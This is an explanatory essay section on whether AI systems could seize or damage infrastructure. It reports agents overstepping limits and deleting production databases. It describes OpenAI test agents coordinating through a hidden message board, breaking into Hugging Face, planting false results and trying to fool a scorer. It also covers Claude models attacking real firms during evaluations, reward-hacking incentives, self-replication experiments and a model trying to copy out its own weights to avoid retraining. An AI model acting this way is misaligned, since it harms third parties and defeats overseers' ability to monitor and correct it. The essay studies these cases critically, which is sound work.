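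The researchers gave the model a few instructions in ordinary language, each with a program that carried it out. They then added a new instruction, and the model wrote a program for it. Suppose the instruction is to put the red block in the nearest bowl. The program gets the positions of the block and the bowls from an object detector, works out which bowl is nearest, and passes the positions of the block and that bowl to the robot's command for moving objects. If the program uses a function that doesn't exist, such as one that finds the nearest bowl, the model writes that function too. These programs can also read the sensors repeatedly and correct the robot's movements, as the water plant's controller does with the pump. But an engineer wrote the controller's program for one job, whereas the model writes a new program for each request.

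A program can be correct and still fail on a real robot. According to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of research on AI that combines code with images and other data, the main difficulty is that code is exact while the physical world is not. For example, a gripper may be badly calibrated or a block may slip. Some later systems restrict what a generated program can do. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), another survey, describes one called Code-BT, which converts the program into a branching plan of checks and actions that constrains the robot as it operates.

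### A robot dog, with and without Claude

For Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in August 2025 trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Both teams first drove their robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, write a program to steer it, and finally make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

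The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. Incorrect online advice led the team without Claude to reject the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint. That team was faster at some other tasks, including writing the steering program, although its program was harder to use.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported three trials in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and its move to each new task. The times below cover the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

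| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

The human times are a rough standard because they come from two teams on one day. All the participants normally used Claude at work, so losing it may have slowed the second team more than it would slow other people. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a drop from three hours to ten minutes. Opus 4.1, the model in the first experiment, had also got stuck connecting to the robot when Anthropic tried it without human help.

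Opus 4.7 could position the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but not precisely enough to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience was able to program the robot to fetch the ball.

### How much the ready-made commands do

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models with different amounts of help from existing software. Models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves. None got a humanoid robot to stand up after a fall. The best model completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks when it directed a simulated arm one movement at a time.

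One obstacle was that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce fewer than one. So the researchers paused the simulation while a model generated its next command, which isn't possible with a real robot. Models did much better when they gave directions such as "forward" or "turn" to a separate program that could already make the robot walk. The best models could then steer a robot through simple surroundings.

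A model can affect the physical world without much physical skill if a manufacturer has already built that skill into the machine. Pumps and door locks take even less skill to operate than a walking robot, because the command may be as simple as "start" or "unlock". The models' failures with humanoid robots are therefore little reason to expect them to fail with simpler equipment.

*Project Pilot*, by Anthropic and Andon Labs, shows that flying a drone through an office is harder. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, divided the job of finding and following a person into five tasks and tried 15 models on them in simulation. On four of the tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat programs written by people working with AI, but it did so consistently on only three. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the human-AI program did, but it also flew into a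 wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

### Assistants in the home

Household assistants can operate locks, lights and heating without writing a program. The assistant's software gives the model a list of devices and the commands each one accepts. If someone says "I'm going to bed", the model might choose the commands to lock the front door, turn off the lights and lower the heating, and the software sends them to the devices. A model that can only choose from a list can still unlock a door, so the worry about AI that writes code is partly misplaced in the home. Researchers have shown that outsiders can misdirect such assistants, for example by hiding instructions in a message the assistant reads.

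Owners and manufacturers can limit the damage. An owner can leave the lock off the list of devices the assistant controls, and some assistants require a PIN before they open a door. A boiler normally has its own cut-out that stops it from overheating, whatever command the assistant sends. However, a house has no control-room staff, so if an assistant turns off the heating while the family is away in January, the pipes may freeze before anyone notices.

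### What AI does at a utility

The guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025 lists uses of AI at each level of a plant, from sensors to business offices. Most of these uses are advisory. AI models alert operators to early signs that equipment is failing, predict when a machine will need maintenance, or recommend a course of action. The main exceptions are the small predictive models that some controllers already run. The agencies list potential uses together with established ones and give no figures, so the list doesn't show how many utilities let AI act by itself.

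Some owners may give AI control of equipment without fully intending to. Manufacturers now build AI into some industrial devices, and the agencies expect more of these devices to have AI that can change how equipment runs. A plant could acquire such a device when it replaces an old part. The agencies advise buyers to insist on knowing what AI a product contains and on being able to switch it off.

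Even a system that only gives advice can cause harm. Suppose a pump develops a fault in 1 of every 1,000 hours, and an AI system detects 99% of faults but raises a false alarm in 1% of fault-free hours. Over 10,000 hours, it will raise about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones. Operators who learn that most alarms are false may ignore a real one. They may also rely on the system so much that they overlook anything it misses. CISA and its partners warn about both false alarms and overreliance.

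The agencies advise owners to limit how much an AI system can control without a person in the loop, because a problem can get worse before operators know about it. They want the process to return to ordinary automation or manual operation if the AI fails. They also prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant.

At the water plant described earlier, this could mean that the AI system receives copies of the tank readings and recommends raising the upper limit from 4 metres to 4.2. An operator decides whether to make the change. If the AI system stops working, the controller keeps using its existing limits. The AI system can still give bad advice, but it can't start the pump. But the agencies' guidance is voluntary, and an owner who wants to save labour can let the AI system change the limit itself.

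### Accidents by coding agents

An accident and a takeover can both begin with a command that nobody wanted. In an accident, the AI system does damage with permissions it already has and the owner has to repair it, whereas in a takeover the system keeps control against the owner's wishes.

The best-known accidents involve agents that write and run code. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a "code and action freeze" was supposed to prevent any changes to the system.

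On 24 April 2026, the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds and needed only one command to the company's cloud provider (Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The command also wiped the backups and caused a 30-hour outage (Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

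Both accounts come mainly from the customers and describe unauthorised actions, meaning things an AI agent does outside the limits its operators set, whatever the reason. Press reports said the agents "admitted" or "confessed" what they had done, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted. Nothing known about either case suggests the agent was trying to take over the company's systems.

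The PocketOS accident also shows that step 6 contains two separate claims, that people could not stop an AI system and that they could not undo what it did. Nobody could realistically have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds, but the company did undo it. Physical damage is often harder to undo than the loss of a database, which a company can restore from a copy. Deaths are irreversible, and a company has to dig up and replace a burst water main.

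People can prevent some accidents if they have time to check the AI system's work. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which makes code-review tools, told Fortune (2026) about AI-written code that looked valid but would have crashed his company's database if deployed.

A robot nearly caused an accident during Project Fetch. The team using Claude told it to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. Claude had written most of the program, but a person made the arithmetic mistake. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone, which would not have been possible with a much larger machine.

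### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). A high-risk system must allow the people who oversee it to intervene or stop it, which is relevant to step 6.

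These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect on 27 July delayed them, as the law firm Cooley reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products.

The high-risk class is also limited to systems that directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines. The organisation using the system must be officially designated as critical, so the same system can be high-risk at one water company and not at another. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply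 by August 2030.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights as high-risk. A system that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage is not high-risk, because the operator decides what to do and the grid can run safely without the system. The guidelines also exclude systems that only improve efficiency and don't directly protect the infrastructure. A system that runs pumps to save electricity might therefore be exempt from the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even though people have given it control of the pumps.

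The US state of Montana has a law on infrastructure that AI controls, but it doesn't require an off switch. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as introduced, would have required owners to be able to disable the AI system and return to human control within a reasonable time. It would also have required them to test a plan for running the facility without AI. Legislators removed both requirements before the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms the removal of the off switch requirement.

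The law now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the owner to write a reasonable risk management policy, but only "after deploying the system". It covers AI that makes consequential decisions or is a substantial factor in them. The version the Montana Legislature passed excludes most chatbots and AI intended for narrow procedural tasks. The act's main purpose is to protect the private use of computers from government restrictions.

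### Whether owners' limits are enough

Delegation seems more likely to lead to harm than a break-in, because it avoids the two steps that have stopped most attackers and gives owners a reason to take part. Owners may also supervise less as the systems improve. Anthropic and Andon Labs point out that people at first approved nearly every action a coding agent took, but within months were letting agents do long tasks with little intervention. They expect similar pressure to supervise robots less once models are reliable enough that human oversight seems like a burden.

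The usual reply is that owners choose which commands the AI system can send, can disconnect it, and can keep safety devices that work without it. A model that only forecasts demand for water cannot open a valve. This reply is convincing for a plant that follows the agencies' guidance, but it depends on what enforces these limits.

Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked it to. It could still delete the database and the backups, so the limit depended on the model following its instructions. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete them, the same mistake would have produced an error message. The equivalent of that permission limit at a waterworks is a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the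 tank is too full, regardless of the AI system's instructions.

So far, AI agents acting with their owners' permission have damaged databases rather than machinery, and there is no confirmed case of an AI system seizing industrial equipment. This supports the view that accidents are more likely to come from delegation than from seizure. It gives less support to the fear of a lasting takeover, because an owner who has connected an AI system can usually disconnect it. Disconnecting it helps less if the owner has come to depend on it. For example, a utility that no longer employs people who can run its pumps by hand could switch the AI off and still be unable to supply water.

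## Whether AI systems act without being told to

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working for the company when it violated its instructions. This fits the wording of step 5, that an AI system would act without anyone telling it to, though few people would call it a machine turning against its owners. People describe at least three kinds of behaviour as acting without being told to: overstepping, pursuing a goal that nobody assigned, and seeking power.

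An AI agent oversteps when it goes beyond set limits to finish an assigned job. Suppose a water company tells an agent to cut its electricity bill, and the agent finds a password and uses it to change pump settings it isn't allowed to touch. To show that this is overstepping, an investigator has to know the job and the limits, and find that the forbidden change helped cut the bill. An agent that is overstepping can also be expected to stop once the bill is low enough.

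An agent with an unassigned goal works towards something nobody asked for. The water company's agent might start collecting customers' personal records, which have nothing to do with electricity. The best evidence of such a goal would be effort that continues after the job is finished or makes the job harder.

An agent that seeks power tries to gain and keep access or resources whatever its job is. If an agent steals one password, that is weak evidence of power-seeking, because a password can help with almost any job. The evidence would be stronger if agents with unrelated jobs all collected passwords they didn't need, kept them after finishing their work and resisted attempts to take them away.

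None of this evidence can settle whether an AI system wants anything in the way a person does, but the water company would have a problem in all three cases either way.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI told the agents that other methods would fail. It meant them to work separately and without internet access, and had not asked them to attack Hugging Face.

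Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though nobody had intended that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

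METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI. The investigators studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work, which include the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, and the flags they already had would have earned full marks.

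About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the scorer worked. The Decoder initially described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They took login credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected, and it doesn't describe any damage to physical equipment.

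Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

### What the agents were after

The attack was clearly an overstep, and some agents acknowledged this in their reasoning. One wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

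It is less clear whether any agents had a goal that no one had assigned them. Some did work that couldn't help with their tasks. They left scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, or risked failure by taking part in experiments so that other agents could learn from the results. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their tasks and began to look for access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

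The agents got that goal from other agents, not from a person. OpenAI had trained the main model to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents may have taken one another's requests as instructions. Agents could still put their assigned task first. Minutes before finishing, the agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own because it judged the risk to its task too high.

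Some evidence could point to power-seeking. Agents collected far more access than they had been given, and OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. But access was useful for cheating, and some agents stopped pursuing it when it no longer seemed to help. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating pursued Hugging Face's network as a possible route to the programs the agents had been told to attack. It seemed to abandon this route when others found no connection, although the record of its work ends soon afterwards. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, one agent just told the others that a credential no longer worked.

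Fortune (2026) reports a similar view from Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously exploring what it could do. The agent still did serious damage, and Carreira was judging its behaviour from outside.

The agents also inserted false results into the records of their own work, apparently as small tests. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of the records they examined, or about 7%. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that most of their attempts at deception were aimed at the automatic scorer. But human investigators rely on the same records, so a method that deceives a scorer could also mislead people trying to stop an agent.

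The investigation cannot rule out worse motives. OpenAI limited it to events up to 13 July, although agents regained administrator access to the company's systems on 19 July. The investigators could not question the main model, and their remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

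### Claude and three real organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The break-ins happened in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

In each case, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a flag. The instructions said that everything was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet.

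| Model | What it did | Harm | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package on a public website | The package ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from a security company to get further into its network | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was a simulation |
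| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Gained unauthorised access to the company's live systems | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic reports no effect on physical equipment. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

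Claude's actions are easier to excuse than those of OpenAI's agents, because Anthropic had told it to attack the systems it found and had wrongly said that none of them were real. This excuse is weakest for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. The company was judging its own products, but the details it published support its claim, because each model kept looking for the flag it had been told to find.

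Other tests and incidents also show AI systems overstepping. In 122 test runs with safeguards switched off, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs (about 8%). In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Overstepping has therefore happened repeatedly, but these cases are weak evidence about motives, because a system could take the same forbidden action to complete its assigned task or to pursue some other goal.

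### Faulty tests or too much persistence

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure in the models' behaviour. In this view, people gave the agents false information or poorly isolated test environments, and the agents behaved roughly as one would expect under those conditions.

There is plenty of evidence of human failure at OpenAI too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, a team noticed an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but OpenAI says the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company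 believes the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

If configuration is the main problem, better configuration should make such incidents rare even as models become more capable. Agents would need sealed networks, tasks that can be completed, clear limits and constant monitoring. OpenAI has some evidence for this. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. But the company ran this experiment itself and calls the results preliminary.

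The other reading is that the human mistakes gave the agents an opportunity but don't explain why the agents took it. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Persistence is useful when a model has to work on a hard problem for several hours, but it becomes dangerous when the problem has no permitted solution and the model keeps trying to solve it.

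Training can encourage this by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earn a high score. Suppose that a task can't be completed honestly. Stopping and reporting the problem earns a reward of r, and cheating earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If cheating works with probability p, its average reward is

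p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Training therefore favours cheating whenever the chance of getting away with it (p) is greater than the reward for stopping (r). If stopping earns nothing, even a 1% chance is enough. If stopping earns 0.2, cheating has to work more than 20% of the time.

In its training records, OpenAI found examples of AI systems acting without being told to. It had told one agent to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent found that it could take full control of the computer, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. Attempts to probe and exploit the computer system became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

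If persistence is the main problem, we would expect agents to overstep in ordinary jobs unrelated to hacking, to overstep more often when they work for longer, and to find new routes when people close old ones. In May, an agent tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access when it couldn't reach files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. OpenAI also found that the longer its agents worked on ExploitGym, the more likely they were to join the message board. It blocked the known routes to the internet on 5 and 6 July and restarted its tests on 7 July, but agents had found another route by the next day.

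The model's persistence also contributed to Anthropic's incidents, although Anthropic emphasizes the faulty configuration. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its malicious package, and the account required an email address. It tried to get a phone number so it could register an email address, and when it couldn't find a free number, it tried to obtain money to pay for one. That also failed, so it found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. Anthropic accepts that these efforts went too far, whatever the model believed about its surroundings, and plans more training to prevent them.

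The two readings are compatible, and both companies are changing their training as well as their test environments. But the readings differ on how much safety an owner can expect from good configuration alone. Researchers could test this by giving capable agents impossible tasks on a well-sealed network, with clear limits, and counting how often they try to break out, including failed attempts. The agents should seldom try if the main problem is configuration, but should try often and be stopped by the barriers if it is persistence.

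The evidence so far suggests that persistence is dangerous in itself, and that the amount of harm it does depends on configuration. False instructions can explain why Claude attacked a company it took to be fictional, but not why agents carried on with actions they recognised as unauthorised. A hundredfold improvement does not remove the risk when a company runs many agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands in July. If the improvement applied directly to the 700 that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have done so, and a single agent was enough to set up the main message board.

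Developers may be able to train models to be less persistent when they should stop. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of the three to stop when it concluded that its target was real, although one run is very little evidence. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and for asking for help or stopping safely, which raises r in the calculation above.

### What this means for a pump

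None of these incidents involved machinery, so applying them to physical systems assumes that an agent running equipment would behave much as these agents did on computers. Suppose an agent has to keep the water in a tank between 3 and 4 metres deep, and a burst main makes that impossible. A safe agent would report the problem, but an overly persistent one might use an engineer's password to divert water from another district, leaving a hospital there without water. It would be doing its assigned job, without needing a goal of its own or any interest in power.

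The 2026 cases support this part of step 5. AI agents have broken into organisations that no person told them to attack, sometimes after recognising that they shouldn't. The evidence that agents pursue goals no person gave them is weaker, and comes mainly from agents that took up one another's projects. None of the cases establishes that an AI system sought power for its own sake. Both OpenAI's agents and Claude started from a hacking task that people had given them, so the idea that an AI system would decide by itself to seize the power grid goes well beyond the evidence.

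## What it means for an AI system to write its own code

The woman over 55 who told YouGov's AI interviewer that AI "will start writing its own code -- it's doing that even now" was not hostile to the technology. She had just said that she believed in AI and had seen its uses in medicine. Her remark contains a prediction and a claim about the present, and whether either is true depends on what "its own code" means. It could mean that an AI system does any of these things:

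- writes programs for people to use
- writes software that a company uses to train its next AI model
- changes its own parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, while it is running
- copies itself to another computer

AI systems write programs for people every day. They also write a growing share of the software behind their successors, under human supervision. In experiments, models have copied themselves to other computers when researchers told them to. No commercial model is known to have changed its own parameters on its own initiative, which would be the closest match to the idea of a machine that rewrites itself.

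The last two meanings matter most for step 6, the claim that people could not stop an AI system. A system that could change its parameters might remove limits its developer had trained into it, and if a system could copy itself, the copies might keep running after its developer switched off the original.

### Why editing code would not rewrite a model

The pump's controller starts the pump when the water is under 3 metres deep because an engineer wrote that rule into its program. Changing the 3 to a 2 changes when the pump starts. A language model has no such rule in its code for, say, refusing to help a burglar. It consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and the code that runs it multiplies and adds them in a fixed order to work out which piece of text should come next.

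Suppose a tiny model reads messages and starts a pump whenever this score is above zero:

score = 0.8 × (number of times "start" appears) − 0.5 × (number of times "don't" appears)

For the message "don't start", the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the model wrongly starts the pump. If the 0.5 becomes 1.2, the score is −0.4 and the pump stays off. The code is the formula, which stays the same in both cases while only a parameter changes.

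Developers find better numbers through training. A separate program compares the model's answers with the desired ones, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves it slightly, and repeats this many times. One model tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has about 122 billion parameters, stored in a file of roughly 119 gigabytes. Usually no single number in such a file stands for "don't", so an agent couldn't open the file and correct a line as it could in a program.

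In ordinary use, the software reads the parameters without changing them. An agent may keep notes from one job to the next. These can change what it does, but they are only text that the model reads along with the request. An agent that had the parameter file, a training program and enough computing power could in principle train a changed version of itself. It would then have to replace the running version with the new one, which might behave in ways that neither the agent nor anyone else predicted.

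A model can also affect its parameters indirectly, by how it behaves during training. When the OpenAI agent took control of a computer to change the time on a practice post, it didn't edit its parameters, but the reward it earned pushed them in a direction OpenAI hadn't intended.

An agent can edit the program around the model, which is ordinary code. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written about 90% of its own code. This fits the woman's words almost literally, but that code passes requests to the model and runs the model's commands. It doesn't contain the model's parameters.

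Changes to that surrounding program can still affect a system's abilities and safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes how better instructions and tools raised a leading model's score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model. The surrounding program may also require a person to approve each command. If an agent has permission to edit that program and nobody checks the edits, it could remove this safeguard without changing the model's parameters.

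### Writing the software behind the next model

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers the company's code in general, much of which presumably has nothing to do with training Claude, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) presented it as a share of Claude's own code. The 80% figure counts lines in finished software and leaves out experimental scripts. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more with scripts included.

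The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity. Even if engineers really did write code eight times faster, AI development would speed up by much less. Anthropic refers here to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

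overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If writing code is half of the work and that half becomes eight times faster, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster. It can never get more than twice as fast, however quickly the code is written. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

Two of Anthropic's experiments are closer to the idea of AI building AI. In one, the company asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was and don't apply to real training runs.

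In the other experiment, Claude agents worked on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

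Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest a better step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's step 64% of the time. Anthropic repeated the test with moments when the researcher had chosen well, and models did better only about 20% of the time.

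In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, based on its internal work records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The scale has a higher level, at which AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person involved. Claude had not reached that level in any area Anthropic measured.

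All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic has reason to exaggerate, since the figures advertise its product, but its caveats mostly make the results less impressive.

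The evidence supports the claim that AI helps to build its successors, but not that Claude decides what they will be like, because people still choose the goals and judge the results. Anthropic describes a more gradual danger. If models do most of the development work and people can't check it all, rare faults in today's models could be passed on to later ones and become more frequent, even if no one tells a model to change its successor.

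### Copying a model to another computer

Copying a model means moving its parameter file to a suitable computer, installing the software that runs it, and starting it. To act as an agent, the copy also needs the surrounding program and its instructions.

The AI Security Institute tests skills a model would need to copy itself without help, such as buying computing power or passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove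 that a model could copy itself or would try to.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole process in 2026 by telling each model to break into a computer and set up a working AI model there. The results below exclude attempts in which the model refused.

| Model | Parameters it copied | Attempts | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 36 | 6% |
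| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models' parameters on their own systems. To copy itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own parameter file. Refusals also reduced copying. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 attempts, so it produced a working copy of another model in only 15% of them.

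Qwen3.6-27B also copied itself from one machine to the next. The researchers gave it a single instruction on a computer in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, it had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy starting the next. The researchers then stopped the experiment.

The targets were much easier than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no further defences, and each stored login details in a place where a real web application rarely would. The researchers also told the models where to find the targets, and equipped the targets with the powerful processors that AI models need. Only a small fraction of computers reachable from the internet have suitable processors, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main obstacle.

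The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy on average. A copy that makes n attempts, each with probability p of success, produces n × p new copies on average. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, four attempts per copy would be enough. A larger Qwen model succeeded only 6% of the time on its third machine in a row, and at that rate each copy would need 17 attempts. Success rates would presumably be lower against well-defended computers, but better models would raise them.

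All of this concerns ability, and the models were following instructions. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had not seen models spontaneously try to replicate themselves in its tests. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its parameters in 35–80% of trials, after researchers had trained it on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. A model can therefore try to copy itself without a direct order, at least in circumstances researchers have set up to test for it.

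### Switching off a model in a data centre

A model in a company's data centre is a program running on servers that the company owns or rents. Staff can stop the program, cancel the passwords its agents use, or cut the power to the servers. A popular model runs on many servers at once, so staff have to stop it on all of them, but no model, however intelligent, can run without hardware.

Knowing when to stop the agents is harder. Someone has to notice the problem, recognise the agents as the company's own, and have the authority and willingness to stop them. In July, OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents after Hugging Face shut them out. Staff must also remain able to shut the agents down. There is no known report that those agents used their administrator access at OpenAI to prevent anyone from stopping them.

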